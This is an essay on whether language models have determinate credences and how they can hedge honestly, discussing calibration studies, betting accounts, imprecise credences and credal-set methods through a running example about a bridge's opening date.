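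Eikema and colleagues limit the problem by keeping all ten answers to each question in their original proportions, so that training adds hedges without pushing the model toward any one name. To check this, they sampled 20 answers to each question before and after training. The mix of answers before and after differed only slightly more than two batches from the untrained model did. Accuracy fell from 23.6% to 21.9% on PopQA and from 44.7% to 41.4% on another dataset.

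Cacioli's second run was done without such care. Accuracy on trivia fell by 7.5 percentage points, so many of the labels described answers that the model no longer gave. On a multiple-choice test not used in training, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, possibly because the model had learned to answer in a shorter format. A developer can sample the model again and write new labels, but any later training may make those out of date too.

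It is also unclear whether the labels should describe the confidence of the pre-trained model or the post-trained one. Yona and colleagues would like post-training to preserve the pre-trained model's uncertainty, since it is usually better calibrated. But if post-training has made the model itself more confident, and not just its wording, then hedges that match the pre-trained model would misreport the post-trained model's confidence.

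### Hedging without sensing

Even with fresh labels, a model might learn when hedges usually appear without detecting anything about its own state. Yona and colleagues give the example of the rule of hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure. This rule would often produce the right hedge, because models are usually less sure of obscure things. It would fail on obscure facts a model knows well, and on familiar topics where its answers vary.

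In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for a connection between hedges and confidence without assuming that models use words as people do. A model might use "perhaps" whenever its confidence is very high, and a listener who knew this could still infer the model's confidence from the word. For each of 13 models and 11 sets of questions, they averaged the model's confidence, measured by repeated answers, across all sentences containing a given hedge. They then tested how well that average predicted the model's confidence when it used the hedge again.

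For GPT-5, the prediction was off by an average of 0.11 on new questions from the same set and 0.26 on questions from a different set. For example, if its "likely" went with a confidence of 0.8 on trivia, it might go with about 0.55 on mathematics. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more consistent, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges also differed little in confidence. Within a set of questions, the typical spread between their average confidences was only 8% of the mean, compared with 29% for Llama3.1-8B. Confidence is easier to predict when it is nearly the same for every hedge, but readers then learn little from the model's choice of hedge.

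Most models kept their hedges in a similar order across question sets when plain statements were included as an option. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation was 0.88, but it dropped to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out the plain statements. The model was fairly consistent about whether to hedge but much less consistent about which hedge to use.

They also tried instructions like MetaFaith's, which tell a model that it is good at sensing its uncertainty. In all four models they tested, the hedges became harder to tell apart. The spread fell from 22% to 15% of the mean in Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 29% to 13% in Llama3.1-8B. Such prompts had raised faithfulness scores in the earlier study, and a model that moves all its hedges towards the middle would show both higher scores and a smaller spread.

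A better test of whether models sense their own state would compare models with different knowledge. A researcher could train each of two models twice, once on hedges that match its own confidence and once on hedges that match the other's. If a model detects its own state, it should learn its own hedges more easily than the other's. If it learns both equally well, it is probably relying on how hard the question looks. Yona and colleagues list comparing models as one way to investigate this. Shuffled labels like Cacioli's cannot distinguish the two explanations, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to question difficulty as well as any link to the model's own state.

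## Are a model's credences any more determinate than its beliefs?

Teaching a model to hedge honestly makes sense only if it has a degree of confidence for its hedges to match. The hope was that a model could have one even without settled beliefs. A sceptic could argue that the case against settled beliefs counts against credences as well:

1. We gave up the idea that a model has outright beliefs because different ways of asking it a question produce different answers.
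2. Different ways of measuring its confidence in a claim produce different figures.
3. If disagreement between methods is a good reason to give up belief, it is an equally good reason to give up credence.
4. So we should give up credence too.

Suppose a researcher asks a model how sure it is that a certain bridge opened before 1900, and it says 95%. She then asks whether the bridge opened before 1900, requiring an immediate one-word answer, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.80. When she lets it reason first, it answers "Yes" in 60 runs out of 100 and "No" in the other 40. The model seems to be 95%, 80% or 60% sure, depending on the method.

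Some people doubt that models have beliefs for reasons other than conflicts in their answers. Williamson describes a juror who raises her probability that the accused is guilty as strong evidence comes in, but puts off forming an outright belief until she has heard the lawyers' closing arguments. She has no outright belief about his guilt, although nothing she says is inconsistent. If a model is like the juror, it lacks outright belief for a reason that doesn't affect its credence, so the sceptic's argument doesn't apply to it.

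Conflicting answers can be evidence of a credence. If a model has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and says "yes" in proportion to its credence, about 60 out of 100 answers should be "yes" and 40 "no". A credence near 0.5 would also explain why slightly different wording changes the answer. Credence therefore accounts for some of the evidence that made belief look doubtful. It doesn't explain why the model gave 95% both to a claim and to its negation in the complaint example, or why three measures of confidence disagree in the bridge example.

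Researchers often treat the measures as interchangeable. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) uses all three as proxies for a model's belief in its own answer. If the measures are proxies for one thing, their disagreement is a problem. But the figures for the bridge may describe different things. The 0.80 comes from before any reasoning and the 0.60 comes from 100 separate pieces of reasoning, so they may differ as a student's hunch differs from her worked answers. The sceptic's second premise is true of the figures, but it is a problem for credence only when the figures concern the same claim at the same stage of the model's work.

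The third premise is the weakest. If three people judge a tree's height by eye and say 14, 17 and 21 metres, we don't conclude that the tree has no height. Disagreement between methods is a reason to deny that something exists only if the best explanation is that there was nothing to measure. This applies equally to beliefs and credences, so someone persuaded by the tree example could use that parity to keep both. We would need to find a difference between them to justify keeping one and rejecting the other.

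### Settled belief with unsettled credence

A model's yes-or-no belief can be determinate even when there is disagreement about its exact credence. For now, we assume the Lockean thesis that belief is credence above a threshold. The table shows whether the model believes, at each of three thresholds, that the bridge opened before 1900.

| Measure | Figure | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.9 |
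|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.95 | believes | believes | believes |
| Token-level probability | 0.80 | believes | believes | does not believe |
| Sampled frequency | 0.60 | believes | does not believe | does not believe |

If belief requires a credence above 0.5, the model believes the claim whichever measure is right. This would be true even if there were no fact about whether its credence is 0.60 or 0.95, just as the Sahara is definitely larger than France although it has no exact edge and so no exact area. If belief requires a credence above 0.9, some measures imply that the model believes the claim and others don't, so its belief is as unsettled as its credence.

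A model's credence can also be more determinate than its belief. Suppose all three measures gave 0.85. The credence would be settled, but if the threshold for belief is vague and lies somewhere between 0.8 and 0.9, there might be no fact about whether the model believes the claim. Which state is more determinate therefore depends on how far apart the measures are and where the threshold lies.

A threshold of 0.5 is low, but Mandelkern and Dorst would not object to it, because they think belief can require very little confidence. Williamson would reject any threshold, because he ties belief to a disposition to rely on a claim. He adds that a believer may rely on the claim less readily as the stakes rise. A model might therefore include the bridge's date in a casual timeline but check it before including it in a legal document. Whether the model believes the claim could then be clear in most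 settings and unclear in a few, whatever the three figures are.

### Is credence more determinate than belief, or less?

There are four main answers to the sceptic, and different evidence would support each.

The proposal about honesty benefits most if credence is more determinate than belief. Hofweber and colleagues define credence by assent, which gives a number for every claim that someone can put to the model. If "Yes" and "No" are the model's only answers to the question about the bridge, its credence is 0.80. The 95% and the 60 runs are then further facts about the model, not alternative values for its credence.

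But a definition can settle belief just as easily. Suppose a model believes a claim whenever its credence, so defined, is above 0.5. Nearly every claim would then get a definite yes or no, so the definition gives credence no advantage over belief. It also makes it doubtful that the number is really a credence. Keeling and Street distinguish behaviourists, who treat a credence as a summary of an agent's consistent choices, from mentalists, who treat it as a state that causes those choices. They think that researchers who attribute credences to models are mentalists, because a mere summary could not give any insight into how a model processes a question. They also think these researchers mean the same kind of state that people have and not a similar one, which we might call a "schmedence", but a number that exists by definition could easily be a schmedence.

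Evidence for this first answer would therefore have to come from outside the definition. A model with a credence of 0.80 in the claim about the bridge should be willing to risk up to 4 points to win 1 by betting on it. It should also need stronger evidence to change its mind than it would with a credence of 0.60. If the assent figure predicted this behavior for many claims, and predicted it better than the stated or sampled figure, it would be reasonable to call it the model's credence.

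A second answer is that belief and credence are equally indeterminate. The best case for it is that credences may be a kind of belief. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, considers whether a credence is a theoretical posit that helps to explain behaviour, a basic mental state, or a thought about probability, and defends the third view. On this view, if Amy has a credence of 0.5 that her parcel has arrived, she has the thought that her evidence makes this 50% probable. On the most popular version of the view, that thought is an outright belief. A model without settled beliefs would then have no settled credences either, because it would have no settled beliefs about probability.

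Lennertz discusses a well-known objection. Suppose a mathematician tells Amy that her parcel has arrived if and only if a certain mathematical statement is true, and Amy can't work out whether it is. She knows that her evidence settles whether the parcel has arrived, so she doesn't believe that the evidence makes delivery 50% probable. Yet a credence of about 0.5 seems reasonable. Lennertz replies that Amy may *accept* that delivery is 50% probable, which means relying on that figure in a particular context without being committed to its truth. On one version of his reply, accepting this is itself having a credence, so a person's credence could vary with the context. If the same is true of models, the stated 95% and the immediate 0.80 could each be right in its own conversation.

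To support the view that a model's beliefs and credences are equally indeterminate, researchers would need to find that its yes-or-no answers and confidence figures become inconsistent on the same claims and under the same changes of method. The complaint example fits, because both the model's "yes" and its 95% contradicted what it said about the negation. The bridge example does not, because every measure gives the claim a probability above 0.5.

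This leads to a third answer, that credence is less determinate than belief because having an exact credence requires more than having a belief. Titelbaum, in *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, uses the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's distinction between three kinds of concept. We can say that a room is warm, that it is warmer than another room, or what its temperature is. Likewise, we can say that someone believes a claim, is more confident of it than of another claim, or is 80% confident of it. Titelbaum finds that people can't always make even the comparisons. He may be unable to say whether he is more confident that humans have warmed the climate or that the Democrats will lose the next presidential election, though he thinks each is more likely than not.

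A precise credence requires more stable comparisons than a belief does. Suppose someone draws a ball at random from an urn of 100 balls, numbered 1 to 100. If the model is more confident in the claim about the bridge than that the ball's number is 79 or lower, but less confident than that it is 81 or lower, its credence in the claim is about 0.80. A researcher who halves the remaining range each time needs about seven comparisons to get this close, and all of them have to be stable. If believing the claim means having a credence above 0.5, only the comparison with 50 balls has to be stable for the model to believe it.

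If this third answer is right, measures will usually agree about which side of 0.5 a claim is on, less often about which of two claims is likelier, and least often about exact figures. Suppose that the model's figures for a second claim, about a railway station, are 0.90, 0.70 and 0.55. All three measures then rank the bridge above the station, although they disagree about both figures. Real models may not show even this agreement about ranking. In *Confidence Under the Hood*, even GPT-4's stated and token-level confidence ranked answers in rather different orders, so for that model the comparisons were unsettled too.

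The last answer is that a model has a determinate credence and the methods measure it badly. Keeling and Street take this possibility seriously, and *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a credence from its measurements mathematically. It defines a model's *confidence function* as the credence the model gives to each possible answer, counting answers with the same meaning as one. Stated, token-level and sampled figures are only *estimators* of this function. The researchers then test whether the estimates fit any coherent confidence function, for example across logically related prompts.

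Coherence alone doesn't determine which figure is right. If each method assigns the remaining probability to the claim that the bridge opened later, the three pairs are 0.95 and 0.05, 0.80 and 0.20, and 0.60 and 0.40. Each pair adds up to 1, so all three are coherent.

The best support for a hidden credence would be an internal state that appears before the model answers and explains all three figures. For example, the state might correspond to 0.80, while a habit of sounding sure raises the stated figure to 0.95 and errors in long chains of reasoning lower the sampled figure to 0.60. If researchers then lowered that state a little, all three figures should fall. A defender can always propose a hidden credence and blame the methods for missing it, so the proposal has content only if the defender also explains how each method goes wrong in a way that can be checked on other questions.

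### The same doubts about people

Philosophers have argued for a century about whether people's credences are determinate, and many of the arguments also apply to models. Frank Ramsey suggested in a 1926 essay that we can measure a person's confidence by the bets she will accept. Some of his successors went further and treated credences as only dispositions to bet.

Williamson thinks that betting is a moderately good guide to credence but a poor definition of it. A person who refuses every bet on religious grounds may still have credences, such as a high credence that people who bet go to hell. In 2007, Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek objected to defining credence by bets, or by preferences more generally. They imagined a Zen monk who has no preferences between any outcomes but still thinks some things are more likely than others. They concluded that we should treat degree of belief as a basic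 concept rather than define it in other terms.

Offering a bet can also change the credence it is meant to measure. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* argues that a person's credence in a claim can differ from her credence that the claim would be true if she bet on it. Someone may be nearly certain that she will place no bets this week, but she would be foolish to bet on it. Models have a version of this problem for almost any claim, because a bet adds words to the prompt. A model that reads "win 1 point or lose 4" before a question about a bridge may treat the question as a trick. Asking for a percentage adds words too, so part of the gap between 0.95 and 0.80 may come from the wording of the prompts.

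A more ambitious approach uses all of a person's preferences at once. According to a *representation theorem*, if her preferences obey certain rules, they match those of someone who weights the value of each outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. One rule is that if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she prefers tea to water. Under the theorem, only one set of probabilities produces the match, so her credences seem to be determinate.

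The uniqueness depends on assuming that she chooses in that way. Zynda pointed out in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that without this assumption, the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the rules of probability. Suppose two people would make identical choices in any bet about the bridge. One has a credence of 0.80 and weights outcomes by it. The other has a degree of belief of 0.64 and takes its square root before weighting. The second person has a degree of belief of 0.04 in the negation, so her two figures add up to 0.68 instead of 1.

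They might not differ at all, just as 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* builds on Zynda's point to work out when two such descriptions are equivalent. It compares several theories of choice that all fit the same preferences, and concludes that some but not all of them describe the same psychology. This bears on the bridge, because if a model's stated figure were always the same function of its token-level probability, 0.95 and 0.80 might be the same degree of confidence on two scales.

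Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, raise a deeper objection: someone can behave as if she had certain credences without having them. Similarly, a cash machine can be represented as a human bank teller, but it isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes acquires Moriarty's credences and desires while his own preferences stay the same. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and has a high credence that a certain plan would do it, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The representation theorem would assign him his old credences, because it derives credences only from preferences. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise notes that a probability function built from a person's preferences need not correspond to her degrees of belief.

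Meacham and Weisberg add that belief affects much more than choice. Many people would leave a room to avoid brushing a cockroach off a desk, though they know that cockroaches are harmless. Fear and anger can cause beliefs, result from them, or stop them from guiding action. Meacham and Weisberg therefore prefer to treat credence as a theoretical notion based on everyday ideas such as confidence. They think psychologists still have to find out whether that notion is viable.

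If they are right, a researcher who finds that a model's choices fit a credence of 0.80 has learned only that the model can be represented as having that credence. To show that the model actually has it, she would also need to know what produces the choices. The same is true of people, so this doesn't count against models in particular.

### A range instead of a number

Some philosophers respond to these difficulties by allowing a person's confidence to be a set of probabilities instead of a single number, as Isaac Levi proposed in the 1970s. James Joyce, who has defended a similar view, compares the set to a committee whose members each have exact credences. If every member is more confident of one claim than another, so is the person. If the members disagree, the person has no opinion about which claim is more likely.

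The main argument for such imprecise credences is that they fit weak evidence. If you know that one coin is fair but know nothing about the bias of another, a credence of exactly 0.5 in heads for both hides the difference in your evidence. A range from near 0 to near 1 for the second coin shows how little you know about it.

Levi also distinguished a person who has an exact credence but can report it only roughly from one whose state of mind does not favour any one number within a range. He used "imprecise" only for the first case, while most philosophers now use it for the second. In the second case there can still be a fact about what the person's credence is, namely the whole range, and in that sense an imprecise credence can be determinate.

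The range from 0.60 to 0.95 depends on the researcher's choice of methods, so it isn't necessarily the model's credence in the bridge. If she had used only two of the three methods, the range would have been narrower, and a different prompt might have produced 0.45 or 0.99. To count as the model's credence, the range has to show up in what the model does. For example, the model might bet on the bridge whenever the odds would suit someone with a credence of 0.60, bet against it whenever they would suit someone with a credence of 0.95, and decline both bets at the odds in between.

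Adam Elga objected in 2010 that imprecise credences lead people to turn down free money. His argument works with the bridge and two bets offered one after the other:

- **For the bridge:** win 4 points if it opened before 1900, and lose 10 if it didn't.
- **Against the bridge:** lose 3 points if it opened before 1900, and win 15 if it didn't.

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of 1 point if the bridge opened before 1900 and 5 if it didn't, so refusing both is clearly a mistake. A person with an exact credence never refuses both, because the bet that it opened before 1900 is worth taking above a credence of about 0.71, and the bet against is worth taking below about 0.83. But someone whose credence is the range from 0.60 to 0.95 may refuse both, if she is free to refuse any bet that has an expected loss at some credence in her range. The first bet has an expected loss of 1.6 points at 0.60,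 and the second has an expected loss of 2.1 at 0.95.

A defender could say that the person should consider both offers together. Elga replies that the first offer is already in the past when the second arrives, and it is hard to see why refusing the first should change whether the second is acceptable. The problem is a practical one for models, because a model that receives the two offers in separate conversations can't remember its first refusal and plan around it, as a person could.

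Elga's argument is about what credences a rational person should have. It doesn't show that nobody has imprecise credences, just as a Dutch book argument doesn't show that nobody has incoherent ones. If a model refused both of Elga's bets, that would be some evidence that its confidence is a range, and also a reason for its developer to train it differently.

### Do models differ from people in kind?

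People also give different figures for their confidence depending on how someone asks, and *Delusions of Large Language Models* notes that human belief varies with context. The worry about models is more serious only if their confidence varies much more than people's does, or varies for a different reason.

Part of the difference between models and people comes from how we can measure them. Nobody can ask a person the same question about a bridge 100 times and wipe her memory after each answer, or read the probability that she will say "yes" just before she speaks. If psychologists could, they might find the same kind of spread in people. The fact that more measures disagree for models doesn't by itself show that their credences are less definite.

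People, however, have reasons that models may lack to keep different measures of their confidence consistent. Titelbaum's physicist trusts her life to her brakes every morning, and the same confidence shows in how she drives, what she tells a passenger and whether she worries on a steep hill. She remembers what she said last week, and her friends will hold her to it. A model that answers in separate conversations has no record of its other answers. Its developers may also use different rewards to train the confidence it states and the answers it chooses, so one state may not produce both.

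These seem to be differences of degree. People with poor memories and few consequences would also become less consistent over time, and a developer could train a model on its statements and its choices together. The dependence on temperature looks more like a difference in kind, since people have no such setting, but temperature may affect only how a credence turns into words. Alcohol makes some people sound sure of everything, and we don't usually conclude that there was no fact about how sure they were when sober.

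### Noise around a value, or no value?

The disagreement over the bridge could be noise and bias around a true credence, or there could be no single credence behind the figures. More careful measurement can help to separate these. Confidence figures are easier to compare as log-odds, in which 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 become 2.94, 1.39 and 0.41. A simple statistical model of the readings is

L = c_q + b_m + s_qm + e

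where L is one reading of the confidence in claim q by method m. The value c_q is what all the methods share for that claim, b_m is the general bias of the method, s_qm is a quirk of that method on that claim, and e is chance variation between readings.

Averaging repeated measurements removes the random error, e. Averaging a model's credences over different wordings of a question does something similar, and Potash's results suggest that this would help GLM 5.3 much more than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

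Comparing the methods on many other claims reveals b_m. Suppose that, in log-odds, this model's stated confidence is usually 1.6 higher than its token-level probability, and its sampled frequency is usually 1.0 lower. Correcting for this changes the stated confidence from 0.95 to 0.79 and the sampled frequency from 0.60 to 0.80, while the token-level probability stays at 0.80. The methods now almost agree about the bridge, and it would be reasonable to think that they measure a single quantity.

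The corrected figures still don't show how confident the model is. The correction used token-level probability as the standard, and nothing in the figures justified that choice. If the researcher had used stated confidence instead, the same correction would have brought all three figures to about 0.95. Their agreement after correction is evidence that the model has *a* degree of confidence, but measuring it requires something else, such as bets at known odds.

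If the three methods give the same figures on average for other claims, there is no general bias to correct, and the gap over the bridge is a quirk, s_qm. If such quirks are usually as large as the differences between claims, the methods have little in common, and there is little reason to posit one credence behind them. Even then, the model might have a definite credence. Its stated confidence might be too high for bridges in particular because people write about them with great assurance.

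A measure that gives nearly the same reading for every claim should also carry no weight, like a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees. Cacioli's small Gemma model stated near-maximum confidence on almost every trivia question, so differences between its stated and token-level confidence are weak evidence about whether it had a credence. To support the sceptic's argument, measures must vary from claim to claim, give steady results when repeated, and still disagree.

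A more revealing test would be to give the model new evidence and see which figures change. The researcher could show the model a local history that dates the bridge to 1887. If all three figures reflect one credence, they should all rise, allowing for their different scales. If the stated figure rises while the sampled frequency stays at 0.60, separate processes probably produce them. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that language models became less confident when they read irrelevant evidence, and responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence. This breaks the standard rules for updating a credence, but a definite credence can change for bad reasons, as when a person loses confidence in a correct answer because an examiner frowned.

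Such tests need to start from the same point, because every question changes the text the model is working from. A researcher can save a conversation and continue copies of it in different ways, asking for a percentage in one, demanding a one-word answer in another and offering bets in a third. Any differences between the copies must then come from the requests or from how the model responds to them.

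Bets can also distinguish a credence that is a range from one that is a single number. A model with a credence of exactly 0.80 that the bridge opened before 1900 should be indifferent to a bet that wins 1 point if it did and loses 4 if it didn't, so a bonus of 0.1 points should make it accept. If its credence is the range from 0.60 to 0.95, the bonus won't settle whether to accept, because at 0.60 the bet still has an expected loss of 0.9 points. A model that wavers at many different odds and ignores small bonuses at all of them is behaving as if its credence were a range.

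The betting experiments in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* come closest so far to showing that a model's credence can be a single number. GPT-5.6 Terra's choices fitted its stated probabilities however the researchers described the stakes, while weaker models were less consistent. So the answer to the sceptic probably differs from model to model, and the evidence for determinate credences is better for the strongest models, at least for the kinds of cases researchers have tried.

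Persistent disagreement may also arise because confidence has more than one dimension. *Beliefs, degrees of belief, and earthquakes* points out that seismologists could have counted an earthquake's duration as part of its strength, and suggests that belief may also have several closely related dimensions of strength. One might show in a person's choices and another in how she responds to evidence. For a model, the stated figure might determine when it declines to answer, while the token-level figure determines which answer it gives. Both could be definite and measurable, but "How confident is the model?" would have no single answer until someone specified which kind of confidence they meant.

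## What can honesty require when the credence has no single value?

In the bridge example, the model's stated confidence that the bridge opened before 1900 is 95%. It gives "Yes" a probability of 0.80 when it has to answer at once, and reaches "Yes" in 60 of 100 runs when it reasons first. Suppose that a researcher has corrected these figures for every bias she can find, and that no further fact makes one of them the model's credence. A tourist now asks the model how likely it is that the bridge opened before 1900. The matching norm requires the model's words to match its credence, but the model has no single credence.

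### Sentences that fit every figure

One way to repair the norm is to borrow a common treatment of vague words. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, but a man with no hair is bald wherever we draw the line. Similarly, we can call a figure *admissible* if nothing about the model rules it out as the model's credence. A sentence is then clearly honest if it fits every admissible figure, clearly dishonest if it fits none, and neither if it fits only some.

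The table applies this test to the bridge, allowing an exact percentage to be off by two points.

| Sentence | Credences it fits | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm 99% sure" | 0.97 to 1 | no | no | no | clearly dishonest |
| "I'm 95% sure" | 0.93 to 0.97 | yes | no | no | neither |
| "I'm 80% sure" | 0.78 to 0.82 | no | yes | no | neither |
| "More likely than not" | above 0.5 | yes | yes | yes | clearly honest |
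| "Probably not" | below 0.5 | no | no | no | clearly dishonest |

So the norm still forbids some sentences, even though the model has no single credence. This also means the model can honestly use coarse words where it could not honestly give an exact figure. The admissible figures span 35 points, so a sentence that fits all of them must cover a range at least that wide. A percentage could do this only with a margin of 17.5 points on either side, which would make it inexact.

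In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a survey of how people and models express confidence, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) also see an advantage in imprecise words when no precise probability is available. They add that a number can suggest precision that a machine doesn't have. Round numbers suggest less precision because listeners usually take multiples of five as approximate, so someone whose estimate is 52% can say "50%" without misleading anyone. Rounding helps the model in the bridge example only slightly, because no listener would take "80%" to cover both 60% and 95%.

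Many hedges are too narrow as well. On the scale that Eikema and colleagues used for training, "likely" stops at 0.70 and "very likely" at 0.90, so no phrase covers all three figures. Others are very broad. According to Ulmer and colleagues, people use and understand "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Its meaning also shifts with the subject. People take "possible" to mean a higher probability when it refers to deafness than to insomnia, even if the two conditions are equally common.

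A model and its listener may also attach different ranges to the same word. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tests this by asking models to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and comparing the answers with averages from studies of people. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) has models use such expressions in conversational answers and reports that models and people diverge. A sentence that fits every admissible figure as the model understands it might therefore not fit them all as the listener understands it.

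"More likely than not" has a clearer boundary than most hedges, but listeners may take it to mean "only just more likely than not", because they expect a speaker to make the strongest claim she can. That would understate a credence of 0.95. The model can prevent this misreading by adding "but I can't say by how much".

The tourist may find that answer unhelpful. If she is writing a guidebook and prints only dates that are at least 90% likely to be right, she still doesn't know whether to print this one. The model could have helped her with an exact figure, but only by settling something that its own state leaves open.

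A more serious problem is that the verdicts depend on which measures we admit. Suppose the researcher finds a fourth reasonable measure that gives 0.45. "More likely than not" is then no longer clearly honest, and "probably not" is no longer clearly dishonest. Adding a measure can never settle an unsettled sentence. Anyone who wants to excuse a model's statements could therefore keep proposing measures until almost nothing it says is clearly dishonest.

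### Reporting the range

The model could instead say that its confidence is somewhere between 60% and 95%. This treats its credence as imprecise. An imprecise credence is represented mathematically by a *credal set*, which is a set of probability distributions. A claim's *lower probability* is the lowest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and its *upper probability* is the highest.

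Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, built systems that work in this way. They took three small models and trained five *adapters* for each. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. The adapters learned from the same training data but differed in size, in learning rate, in which parts of the network they changed, and in which random sample of the data they saw. If adapter m gives answer a the probability p_m(a), the bounds are

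lower(a) = min_m p_m(a)  and  upper(a) = max_m p_m(a)

Researchers more often average the adapters' probabilities, but averaging hides whether the adapters agree. If two adapters give an answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, the same as if both had given it 0.5.

The system commits to an answer only when that answer's lower probability is above the upper probability of every alternative. Otherwise it returns every answer that no other answer beats in this way. In the bridge example, "before 1900" has the range 0.60 to 0.95, so "later" has the range 0.05 to 0.40. Since 0.60 is above 0.40, the system would commit to "before 1900". With the fourth measure, the ranges would be 0.45 to 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.55. These overlap, so the system would return both answers.

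The rule worked fairly well. Manchingal and colleagues report that on multiple-choice questions, the systems committed to one answer 73–91% of the time, and 89–98% of those answers were right. On questions about a passage of text, the systems committed to 31–48% of answers when given the right passage, but only 4–8% when given a wrong one. A model that commits less often when its evidence is bad does much of what we want from an honest speaker.

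But the width of a range may have little to do with confidence. In one example, a system was given a text saying that families prepare special holiday meals for Diwali, and was asked what they make for the event. The adapters gave the same answer, but some began it with "special" and others with "Special", so the probability of the token "special" ranged from 0.029 to 0.938. A report of "between 3% and 94% sure" would have reflected only this difference in capitalization. The researchers therefore also apply the rule to whole answers, grouped by meaning.

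The range for the bridge came from three measures of one model, whereas Manchingal and colleagues apply one measure to five adapted versions of a model. Their ranges therefore show how much an answer depends on training choices that the data does not determine. If we treated the five versions as a single speaker, like a committee, the range would describe that speaker's state. For an ordinary chatbot with one set of weights, it would describe what the chatbot might have said if its developer had trained it slightly differently.

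The committee also has only five adapters, and the researchers say this tends to make the ranges too narrow. Adding more can only widen the bounds on a fixed set of answers. All five share the same original network, so they can all make the same mistake inherited from it.

When a model reports its confidence as a range, the matching norm requires the ends of that range to match the lowest and highest admissible figures. The test for coarse words is too weak for ranges, because it would count "between 0% and 100%" as honest for every claim. If every measure gave 0.80, a model that said "between 10% and 99%" would be hiding a settled degree of confidence. The model in the bridge example should say "between 60% and 95%", because a wider range would misreport its state even though it would contain every figure.

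A listener can also do more with a range than the objection suggests. Manchingal and colleagues consider a speaker who gains 1 point for a right answer, loses κ points for a wrong one and gets nothing for staying silent. A cautious speaker, who judges each option by its worst case, should answer only if

lower(a) ≥ κ / (1 + κ)

The tourist can use the same rule. With a lower end of 0.60, she can rely on the date as long as the harm from a mistake is no more than 1.5 times the benefit of a correct date. "More likely than not" guarantees only that the figure is above 0.5, so with that wording she could rely on the date only if the harm were no greater than the benefit. If the harm would be four times the benefit, she needs a lower end of 0.80 and should check the date elsewhere.

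A harder objection to answer is that a range needs two exact figures where the model couldn't supply one. If nothing makes the model's credence 0.80 rather than 0.78, it's unclear why the range's lower end should be 0.60 rather than 0.57. The 0.60 came from 100 runs, and another 100 could easily produce 55 or 65 answers of "Yes". Rounding the ends helps, because listeners will take rounded figures as approximate. Anita Yang and others (2026) have studied asking models to state lower and upper probabilities directly, but these could change with the wording of the request, as single figures do.

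### Choosing one measure by convention

We could also choose by convention which figure counts as the credence, just as people agreed on the length of a metre. Yona and colleagues suggest something similar for expressions of confidence. For them, "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" means that it might well give a conflicting one. By this convention, the model should express a confidence of 0.60 in the bridge's age, so both "95%" and "80%" are too high.

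This convention makes honesty definite and easy to check, since a developer can repeat the question and count how often the model gives the same answer. But the tourist asked about a bridge, and under this convention "I am confident" describes the model. If the model learned the date from a mistake that many websites copied, it might repeat the mistake in every run, and "I am confident" would still be true. A developer could also make "I am confident" true of nearly everything the model says by lowering the temperature until its short answers stopped varying.

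A model can repeat itself for reasons unrelated to evidence. Manchingal and colleagues found that one of their systems committed to a refusal on 97% of harmful requests, but to an answer on only 38% of ordinary ones. They attribute the consistent refusals to safety training, which makes every adapter begin with the same refusal. They conclude that commitment measures how consistently a model responds, not whether it should answer.

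Some listeners want to know whether a model would repeat its answer. A company whose employees all ask the same question needs them to get the same reply. A user who learns that the model would probably contradict itself knows not to rely on one reply, and a system that can search the web can use the same signal to decide when to search. Yona and colleagues say that users can act on this information whether or not the model is right. That is true when they are deciding whether to ask again or look elsewhere. But to decide whether to print the date, the tourist needs to know how often the answers that the model repeats are true.

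If a model's answers are right about as often as it repeats them, the two questions have the same answer and the convention does no harm. Otherwise the convention can mislead even when the model follows it perfectly. Confident wording would mean only that the model would give the same answer again, but the tourist would take it to mean that the answer is reliable. Saint Athanasius misled his pursuers in much the same way, with words that were true as he meant them. Yona and colleagues accept that users will need to learn how to interpret expressions of uncertainty.

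Eikema and colleagues' method shows how easy this gap is to miss. Their scale follows how people use hedges, so a reader who sees "likely" will think of roughly the number the researchers measured. That number is the rate at which the model's other answers agree with this one, but she will take it as the probability that the claim is true.

The model could avoid the confusion by saying, "If you asked me a hundred times, I'd say 'before 1900' in about sixty." But this is a claim about the model's behaviour that is either true or false, and it doesn't express a credence. To make the claim honestly in the traditional sense, a speaker would have to believe it, and the point of moving to credence was to avoid needing beliefs.

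### Honesty without an inner target

The remaining option is to require calibration, which compares the model's words with how often it is right instead of with its state of mind. If its claims about bridges are right 70% of the time when it says "95%", it should say "70%" about this one. That figure matches none of the three measures, but calibration doesn't require it to.

We can fault a model by a standard like this without knowing how confident it was. Ulmer and colleagues describe a test from March 2025 in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the sources. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Even if every hedged response was wrong, about 60% of all its responses were both wrong and unhedged. Those chatbots are now old, but users of any chatbot have good reason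 to object to such a record, whatever was going on inside the model.

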